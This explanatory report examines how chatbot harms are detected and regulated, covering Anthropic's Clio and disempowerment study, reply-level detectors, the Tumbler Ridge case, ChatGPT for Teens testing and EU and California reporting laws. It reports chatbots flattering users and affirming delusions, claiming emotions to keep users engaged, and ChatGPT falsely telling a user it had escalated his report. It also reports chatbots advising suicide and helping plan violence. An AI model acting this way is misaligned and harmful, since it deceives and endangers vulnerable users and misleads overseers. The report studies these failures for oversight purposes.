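Doctors and relatives may not recognise such a harm either. Pulitzer Center describes the case of Jim, a 51-year-old British sign-maker who began talking to xAI's chatbot, Grok, for hours at a time and became convinced that it was alive. His family took him to several hospitals and encouraged him to use his laptop because it kept him still. In April 2025, doctors detained him in a psychiatric facility, where he kept using Grok. They now believe that his long conversations with it led to a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to make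 the connection, even though the clearest evidence was in those conversations throughout.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to look for patterns in conversations without staff reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. A model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that represent too few people or conversations, and another automated check looks for any private information that remains. Analysts see the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

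Clio lets an analyst notice a use that nobody had thought to search for. In one case, it revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the similar prompts across many accounts showed that somebody was coordinating the accounts. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes by its existing classifiers, which had flagged harmless discussions of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons.

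In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common uses, but weaker evidence that it can detect rare harms, because it discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, and these can include conversations with the first few people harmed by a new problem. A summary may also omit the detail that made a conversation dangerous, and if someone starts a new chat every night, those chats may appear unrelated.

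### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, with similar privacy protections. The researchers looked for potential disempowerment, where a conversation might lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. A model rated the severity of each risk, and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels.

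The researchers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common, at about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or other personal matters. In the worrying conversations, Claude might enthusiastically confirm that someone was the victim of a plot, declare a user's partner toxic, or write an entire message to a partner that the user then seemed to send unchanged.

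Like OpenAI's estimates, these figures describe a risk, because the researchers usually could not see what people believed or did afterwards. The severe cases are also rare enough for the base-rate problem to matter. If the model had wrongly rated 1 in 1,300 ordinary conversations as severe, false alarms could account for the whole estimate of severely distorted beliefs. The comparison between topics is more reliable, provided the model made mistakes at similar rates across them.

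In the study, users rated conversations with a greater risk of disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were lower when users appeared to have acted on distorted values or sent words that were not their own, and some of these users expressed regret. But ratings remained high when users appeared to have acted on distorted beliefs, so a company that waited for complaints would be slowest to find the cases in which users had come to believe something false.

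Sharma and colleagues also found that, in conversations where users had left feedback, the risk increased between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not say why. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters with it.

### Risk factors across a conversation

Akpinar and colleagues built detectors that score single replies, because a rating for a whole conversation can hide where a problem began. A company can then track the scores over time. The detectors cover eight behaviours, including claiming emotions, promising to agree with the user whatever happens, and asking the user to stay because the chatbot needs company.

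Their best system first uses a simple statistical model to pick out possible instances of each behaviour from a numerical representation of each reply's meaning. The researchers set this model's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of the instances in their development data. A large language model then judges each possible instance three times, and the system reports the behaviour only if most of those judgements are positive.

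On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of the system's detections were right, averaged across the behaviours. It needed 73% fewer judgements from the large model than a system that used the model to check everything, and 97.1% fewer on WildChat, the public collection of real conversations. At the scale of ChatGPT, checking three billion replies a day for eight behaviours, with three judgements for each, would require 72 billion judgements, which a 97.1% reduction would cut to about 2 billion.

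The accuracy figure comes from a set of replies chosen to include many positive examples. The behaviours are probably rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of detections there would probably be wrong. One person supplied all the human labels, and other people might have labelled some replies differently. The system was weakest at recognising claims of emotion, perhaps because a phrase like "I'm glad you told me" can be ordinary politeness.

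Akpinar and colleagues warn repeatedly that their system detects behaviour, not harm. Whether the behaviour harms anyone depends largely on the user's life, which the logs do not record, so even repeated detections are only a reason to look more closely. A company would be misusing the method if it reported its total detections as the number of people harmed.

The method analyses only the chatbot's replies, so staff have less need to label what users wrote about themselves. This improves privacy only to a limited extent, because a reply often repeats what the user has just said. Analysing only replies also means that the system can miss a user in obvious distress if the chatbot's answer contains none of the eight behaviours.

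One case suggests that counting safety flags across a conversation could have revealed harm earlier. In 2025, Allan Brooks gave Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, more than a million words of transcripts from the ChatGPT conversations that had convinced Brooks he had made a great mathematical discovery. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A company that ran such tools on live conversations and added up the results might have noticed the problem long before the conversations ended. But Adler chose an extreme case after the fact, so his analysis does not show how many harmless long conversations would also raise an alarm.

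### What happens to a flagged conversation

When a system flags one person's conversation, the company can change the next reply, ask someone to review the conversation, restrict the account or contact somebody outside the company. The right response depends largely on how much harm a mistake would cause.

In the base-rate example, the classifier flagged about 12 conversations for every true case it caught. Showing a crisis line to 12 people to reach one who needs it is probably worthwhile, since the other 11 can ignore it. Sending police to 12 homes would be much harder to justify. OpenAI already takes several of the less intrusive steps automatically. It has expanded access to crisis lines, moves some sensitive conversations to safer models and suggests breaks during long sessions. ChatGPT for Teens can also alert parents.

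According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, human reviewers read content flagged for possible violence, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They may decide that the user has broken the rules or might carry out an act of violence, that the case needs a more detailed review, or that the risk is low. If they find a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately, ban the user's other accounts and prevent the user from opening new ones.

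Human review is slow and expensive at this scale. If 0.15% of 1.2 billion weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.8 million people a week. Spending five minutes on each would take 150,000 hours, or 5,000 reviewers reading conversations for 30 hours a week. This assumes that the classifier flagging these users raises no false alarms. If half its flags were wrong, the company would need 10,000 reviewers.

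Even a small shortage of reviewers can lead to long delays. Suppose a team can check 1,000 flags a day and receives 1,100. After three months, about 9,000 flags are waiting, and a new one will wait nine days if the team takes them in order. After a year, it will wait more than a month. Reviewing the most urgent cases first helps if the classifier ranks them correctly, but cases it ranks too low may wait indefinitely. The company could also raise the score needed for a flag, which would shorten the queue but miss more true cases.

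Users and their families also report harms, and these reports can go unanswered. The BBC's *I wanted ChatGPT to help me* reports that ChatGPT advised a young woman, Viktoria, on how to kill herself. OpenAI's support team told her mother that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and promised an urgent safety review that might take days or weeks. Four months after the complaint, the company had not shared any findings with the family. OpenAI told the BBC that it had improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, but did not answer questions about the review.

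Some reports may never reach a reviewer. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know. According to Adler, ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review and later claimed that Brooks's distress had automatically triggered a critical alert, but neither statement was true. OpenAI can fix this relatively easily by giving the chatbot a working way to file a report or by training it to send people to the correct form.

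### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's systems found a dangerous user months before a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the company had to decide what to do about her. Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's misuse detection picked up the account, and the company banned it.

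About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it. The company's policy allowed reviewers to involve law enforcement if there was an immediate risk of serious physical harm. Barrientos reports in *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* that some employees had asked the company's leaders to contact the authorities.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 on 10 February 2026 before taking her own life. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she had opened a second account after the ban.

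OpenAI's monitoring worked in that it found the account in June. The decision not to tell police is harder to judge. The attack came about eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent in June. But a rule limited to imminent violence will exclude people who plan slowly. Such a rule is also hard for reviewers to apply, because they can read a user's messages but usually cannot check whether the person owns a gun or has threatened anyone.

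Police can often check those things. Barrientos reports that officers had previously seized guns from Van Rootselaar, so a report from OpenAI would have added to what they already knew. That report might have led them to visit her again, although nobody can know whether a visit would have prevented the killings. A description of gun violence doesn't prove that a user is planning an attack, because people also ask chatbots for help with crime novels and games.

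The ban may have made Van Rootselaar harder to watch. Anyone who saw only the new messages on her other account would have lacked the history that had alarmed staff in June. A ban is a sensible response to spam, but a person considering violence can move to another account or another company's chatbot. If a reviewer thinks a user might hurt somebody, the company needs a reliable way to recognise that person if they return.

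OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new referral guidelines, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort". The claim is weak evidence that the guidelines are good, because OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it made the claim. A fair test would have reviewers apply the guidelines to old cases without knowing what happened next, and would count how many harmless people the reviewers would have reported.

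On 2 September 2026, people present at the shooting, including students, filed 30 court complaints against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety.

### The cost to privacy

All these methods depend on software or people examining conversations that users may have thought were private. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. According to International Business Times' summary of his findings, *Inside Project Lily*, hundreds of contractors read excerpts of real conversations, write down what each user was trying to do, and rate several possible replies from one to seven.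 One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

Project Lily's contractors read conversations for training, not to find users in danger. But reviewers who label conversations for safety would see the same kind of material, and a lot of personal information can remain in it. The contractors do not see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter removes names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifying details, particularly in short conversations. For example, someone who mentions being the only vet in a small town may be easy to identify without a name.

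Each conversation comes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, sometimes including a location. The summary can help a reviewer see that an innocent-looking question is part of a worrying pattern, but it also makes the user easier to identify. To detect more of the harm that builds up over time, a company needs to keep and examine more of each user's history.

Users' consent to this review is weaker than it could be. Some had asked ChatGPT to keep their conversation confidential, apparently without knowing that a contractor might read it. OpenAI did not directly answer when asked whether it had ever explicitly told users about this kind of review. After publication, it pointed to a page saying that people may review content to "improve model performance". The setting that makes conversations eligible for review is on by default for consumer accounts. The Insider's *OpenAI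 платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic told 404 Media, where Cox's report appeared, that people also review real conversations with Claude, but only those of users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models.

If people can opt out of monitoring, estimates of harm could miss much of it, because those who opt out may be the ones who discuss the most sensitive subjects. But if they can't opt out, they might stop confiding in the product or move to one with less monitoring and weaker safeguards. A company could reduce this conflict by using automated methods such as Clio to find general trends and limiting human reading to small random samples and serious individual cases.

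The most severe kind of false alarm is reporting an innocent person to the police. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning a killing, and the review process, including its human reviewers, reports 90 of them but also wrongly reports one in a million other users. It would still report about 1,200 innocent people every week, and only 7% of its reports would be right. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a much lower threshold for referral could overwhelm the police and send armed officers to the homes of people who had written something dark or fictional.

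Automated photo scanning has already led to a false report of child abuse. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin so that a doctor could examine it. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2022.

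## How do outsiders find harms, and what does the law require?

A company that monitors conversations can see what its users write, but rarely what happens to them afterwards. Relatives, doctors, journalists and lawyers may know that someone has stopped sleeping or cut off their friends, but they have to work out whether a chatbot contributed. Even so, outsiders have exposed many of the best-known harms, including those behind the Character.AI and Raine lawsuits.

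### What each channel can find

| Channel | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the company | Plainly wrong or offensive replies | Harms that users enjoy or do not recognise |
| Social media | Sudden faults that affect many people and make a good screenshot | Private, gradual or embarrassing harms |
| Journalism | Detailed personal histories and internal decisions | How common a harm is |
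| Independent tests | Whether a safeguard works under known conditions | How often real users meet those conditions |
| Incident databases | The range of harms in the news | Harms that no newspaper has covered |
| Lawsuits | Chat logs and company records | Harms without an identifiable victim who is willing to sue |

Social media is usually the fastest way for outsiders to find harms. Users took days to expose GPT-4o's flattery and Google's advice to eat rocks. Journalists and lawyers may take months or years, but they obtain details that screenshots can't show. The Raine family's complaint, for example, included a count of the messages that OpenAI's own systems had allegedly flagged for self-harm, though a complaint presents only one side's account.

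Reports to the company could be both fast and detailed, because the company already has the conversation. But companies rarely publish these reports, so outsiders can't tell how many people have complained about the same problem. Researchers can instead search public collections such as WildChat, but those conversations are old and come only from people who agreed to publication.

### A public system for complaints

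A proposal that first appeared in 2025 would collect complaints in a form that outsiders could use. Under the system described in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), people affected by a particular product would report specific experiences with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time to work out how the product behaves. Certain patterns would lead to action, such as an investigation or a rollback.

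Their model is the system that American health agencies use to collect reports of vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation proves little, but reports of it after COVID-19 vaccination were frequent enough to stand out from the usual level, which gave the agencies a specific question to investigate. For an AI product, the administrator could be the company itself, an organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, or an independent body.

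Existing systems do only part of this. Incident databases collect news stories about any AI system, so they provide little information about how one product behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults, usually handle each report separately. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across all conversations, rather than specifically in those that somebody thought had gone wrong. Dai and colleagues know of no public system that meets their definition and covers AI in mainstream use.

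Combining the reports can reveal a sudden rise in one kind of problem. Suppose people send 1,000 reports about a chatbot each week, and about 20 usually mention advice to stop taking a medicine. After an update, 80 do. Even without knowing how many people use the chatbot, the administrator can tell that a fourfold rise in the share of reports is far too large to be chance. The rise could still have an innocent cause, such as a television programme about the problem, so the administrator would read the conversations and check whether the rise was confined to people who had the update.

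The system depends on someone noticing a problem. A man who believes that ChatGPT has helped him make a great discovery will not see anything to report until he stops believing it. Dai and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that users' loved ones could report too. An open form would also attract false or organised complaints, which is another reason to treat a pattern of reports as grounds for investigation, not as proof.

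Dai and colleagues point out that complaints on social media favour faults that are easy to turn into a popular post. But people also post useful evidence without meaning to complain. The researchers cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have noticed this almost as it happened, whereas OpenAI described the growth of deeply personal use as a lesson of spring 2025, about a year later. Posts cannot show how many people used ChatGPT this way, but they could have given the company a reason to investigate.

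### Sorting harms on Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, published in October 2026, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues describe a method for doing this kind of search on a large scale. They collected 5.7 million posts made in 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They then used a language model to identify about 575,000 posts that described harm from AI or serious anxiety about it.

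The model then wrote a short summary of each of these posts and labelled details such as who was affected, how serious the writer thought the problem was and what the AI system had been doing. It built a list of harms from the summaries rather than from an existing list, merging similar topics until 12 categories and 47 narrower ones remained. Finally, it assigned every post to a category so that the researchers could follow each harm over time.

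The list covered the risks experts had already named and added some finer distinctions, particularly about privacy. Posts about three problems grew steadily: privacy and security failures by AI agents, employers adopting AI too early, and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. OpenAI had underestimated that kind of grief when it removed GPT-4o in August 2025.

Two researchers checked the first sorting step by reviewing 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Only 70% of the accepted posts in this sample were about harm from AI. This suggests that about 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts were not, although later steps may have removed some of them.

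Rowe and colleagues also report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts. That figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts, whereas the full collection had about nine rejected posts for each accepted one. The published scores imply that about one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was a mistake. If the same 2% of the roughly five million rejected posts in the full collection were mistakes, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80% of the total. This estimate is based on a single mistake, so the real share could be quite different.

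These errors matter more for counting victims than for spotting a new kind of harm. Some of the 575,000 posts describe fears, and one person can post many times, so the total doesn't measure how many people were injured. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which also made the model that sorted the posts. They plan to publish the summaries but not the original posts, so others will find it easier to check the categories than the accuracy of the summaries.

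### From 8 reports to 77

Incident databases seem to come closer to counting harms. The largest that Rowe and colleagues describe lists more than 17,000 incidents from news around the world and is run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

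Most of the increase disappeared when the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, leaving one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Those three involved four instances of harm. The totals also depend heavily on what counts as an incident. A second collection, the AI Incident Database, had 12 matching entries for 2025, but they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, mainly because one entry included OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal thoughts and another included chatbot characters on several platforms.

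Even a clean list would not show whether chatbots had become more dangerous. The number of reports depends on three things multiplied together: how often people use the product in a relevant way, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. If use triples and nothing else changes, reports triple, even though each conversation is as safe as before. Reports also double if a famous lawsuit makes newspapers twice as likely to cover each harm. To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need the number of users or conversations, which news reports do not contain.

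Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated that number separately. They combined published figures on ChatGPT's audience, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States. They assumed that 0.15% of all chatbot users discussed suicide or self-harm each week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
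|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD database | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Estimated conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated number in which the chatbot responded harmfully | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | almost halved |

By these estimates, total harm grew even though each conversation became safer. Database entries grew nearly six times as fast as the estimated harm, so most of the jump from 8 to 77 would reflect duplicates and more press attention.

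The estimates are much weaker than they look in the table. The researchers took the harmful share from OpenAI's tests of successive ChatGPT models and applied it to every company's chatbot. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the figure of 4 million is probably too high. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's own results, so it isn't independent evidence that chatbots became safer.

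Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in their estimates of harm and 1.5 in their estimates of use, they put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at 59%. They put the probability that the data were inconclusive at 32%, and that both had risen at 10%. For private harms like this one, they mainly recommend using surveys and data from the companies, because individual incident reports will never capture enough cases.

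### ChatGPT for Teens

Independent testers can look for harms without waiting for someone to report one, by creating an account, posing as a user and observing how the product responds. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology and entertainment for children, did this with ChatGPT for Teens.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The company promised stronger protections on sensitive subjects. Since 2025, parents who linked their account to their child's had been able to receive alerts about dangerous conversations, and OpenAI was extending these alerts to eating disorders.

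At the launch, Common Sense Media wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it had not yet had the chance to test the product, so teenagers were already using the new mode when the outside evaluation began. But Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT's earlier protections in July and early August, so it could run the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September and compare the results.

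Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in early October 2026, covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. It rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained different kinds of help.

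| The reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary. With about 200 prompts, the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a difference that large only about one time in 40 if the prompts were independent. They were probably not fully independent, because many belonged to the same unfolding story.

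The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On depression, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. On suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, but the share with at least one kind of resource stayed at 88%. A reply about low mood that recommends a doctor may be adequate without a hotline. About one in eight suicide and self-harm prompts that needed a resource did not get one, both before and after the launch, which is more worrying.

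ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay and generally did not give instructions for self-harm, and the clinicians judged much of its advice sound. After the launch, its replies were about half as long but harder to read, and only 13% of those to the crisis prompts contained a question. Before the launch, nearly all of them had, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger.

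Common Sense Media acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of the new mode from any changes OpenAI made to the underlying model over the same months. It also did not measure how much its reviewers agreed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the replies had changed by September, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT for Teens caused the change.

A smaller finding concerns how OpenAI detects harm. In one conversation, a tester posing as a teenager described hearing voices after four days without sleep, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. If it does this to real teenagers in that condition, their choices may influence which version OpenAI considers better.

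ChatGPT also showed only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. It showed none during three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. A teenager who starts a new chat every half hour could apparently talk all evening without seeing a reminder.

### Why no alert arrived

The most disputed result is that no parent received an alert when testers posing as teenagers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and wrote about these topics for less than five minutes on some accounts and up to an hour on others.

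OpenAI replied that a parent's and teen's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Its spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). The company also said a technical problem may have delayed messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI employees review every flagged conversation before the company contacts a parent, which it aims to do within an hour.

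Common Sense Media checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its interpretation. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, the testers had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched. OpenAI has since added the waiting period to its help pages.

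OpenAI's objection is valid for the accounts that were too new, but it does not explain the lack of alerts from the others. The testers did not report how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark, so the strength of the remaining evidence is unclear. If 15 had, the absence of any alert would imply, with 95% confidence, that the system catches at most about 18% of such conversations. If only five had, the limit would be 45%. Either rate would be poor for a safeguard that parents may rely on, but a test of five accounts would be much less conclusive.

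The testers' own explanation is that alerts depend on a long history of worrying conversations. In their wider testing, they received four alerts, all on accounts they had used for weeks. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first message about a crisis, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the three-hour rule would explain the alerts equally well. A better test would be to link new accounts, ask only homework questions for a day, and then describe a crisis.

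Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem because a parent may link the accounts in response to something alarming that happened that evening. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the Family Online Safety Institute found delays in OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025. Alerts about eating disorders, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, did not start until 10 September.

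Both sides have a stake in the results. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors, though it had no control over the findings. Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a new California law on chatbots and children that OpenAI endorsed. According to the report, ChatGPT failed tests linked to three of that law's requirements. The testers might have been lenient because of the funding, or severe because of the campaign for the law.

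### What invented users can show

In a broader test across companies, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers planning violent attacks and questioned ten popular chatbots. They reported in March 2026 that eight of the ten were typically willing to help. The other two refused more often than not, which suggests that refusal was possible with existing technology.

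Such tests are good at showing that a product does not do what its maker promises. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can estimate a user's age from their behaviour and apply the teen protections automatically. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days and mentioned middle school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teen mode. The test shows that parents cannot count on the switch, but it does not measure how often the switch works for real teenagers, whose accounts may be years old.

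The tests cannot show how common a harm is in ordinary use, because testers choose what to write. Their invented teenagers disclosed a crisis within the first few messages, while a real teenager might hint at it for weeks or never mention it. Test accounts also usually lack a real user's months of saved conversations. A failure rate of 26% on the crisis prompts therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 26% of teenagers in crisis.

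Outsiders can't estimate how many teenagers are affected without knowing how many send messages like these, and only OpenAI has that information. According to Engadget, OpenAI said on the day the report appeared that fewer than 2% of teenage users had spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT. That percentage is hard to interpret without the number of teenage users. If there were 10 million, it could include nearly 200,000 people.

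### The EU's user threshold

European law may give outsiders some of this information. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, places extra duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". Search Engine Journal reports that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation.

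OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to the end of March 2026, about three and a half times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes companies' own figures without endorsing how they counted.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives ChatGPT four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet its new duties. Press reports give different deadlines. PPC Land reports the end of December, which is consistent with the Commission's timeline. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, which is only three months after the designation and seems to be a mistake.

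From then on, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service, including risks to children and to users' physical and mental wellbeing. It must also assess these risks before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Independent auditors will check its compliance every year, and approved researchers can ask for data. The Commission can investigate the systems behind the service and fine OpenAI up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

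A proper risk assessment before the April 2025 update would have had to consider how a more flattering chatbot might affect its users. Researchers with access to data might also calculate rates of harm, which news reports cannot provide. But under the law, the company is the first to judge the risks, and its assessment can miss a harm for the same reasons a test can.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the conversational part. If so, it might not cover a long conversation about loneliness in which ChatGPT never searches the web. The Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service, and its power to investigate related systems suggests a broader reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for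 OpenAI and the EU*, expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

The law takes effect slowly compared with the growth of these products. The duties will begin about nine months after the end of the period in which OpenAI counted 159.1 million users, and ChatGPT must have passed 45 million even earlier. Enforcement takes longer. The Commission designated the shopping service Temu in May 2024 and fined it two years later for failing to assess risks from illegal products. Access to data may also be difficult. By the end of 2025, researchers had withdrawn six of their eight applications to Germany's regulator.

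A threshold based on the number of users also doesn't depend on who those users are. Character.AI, which has many teenage users, had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues cite. It would have fallen below the threshold unless nearly all of them were in the EU.

### Which incidents companies must report

The DSA deals with risks in general. Other laws require companies to report particular incidents to the authorities, but their definitions of an incident leave out most of the consumer harms discussed so far.

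| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices | Serious incidents: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents involving those models |
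| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services, and the methods used to deal with suicidal thoughts |

An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Article 73 would not usually apply to it, even after the Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect. Article 55 is more relevant because it may cover the model that a consumer chatbot runs on. In that case, a death or serious harm to a user's health could be reportable, but a gradual loss of friends, a false belief or a dependence that never becomes a medical emergency probably would not be.

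Establishing cause can also be difficult. Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when a provider establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That works well if a medical device gives the wrong dose. But when a person dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the company and the family may disagree about whether there is a link, as in the Raine case. If Article 55 were applied in a similar way, the company would be the first to decide whether it had anything to report.

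SB 53 is narrower. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed eight people and injured about 25, was below the casualty threshold. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify, nor would an update that made a chatbot sycophantic, however many people received it.

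California's SB 243, passed in 2025, comes closest to addressing the harms of everyday use. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

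That number will be hard to interpret, for the same reason as the 77 entries in the OECD database. The law does not require a count of the users who needed a referral, or of those who needed one but didn't get it. A company could report more referrals because more people were in distress, because it had more users, or because its chatbot got better at recognising crises. It could also be making unnecessary referrals. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder for which the psychiatrists thought none was needed.

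Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that SB 53 does not require public disclosure either. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. As of May 2026, the researchers found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI-specific incidents.

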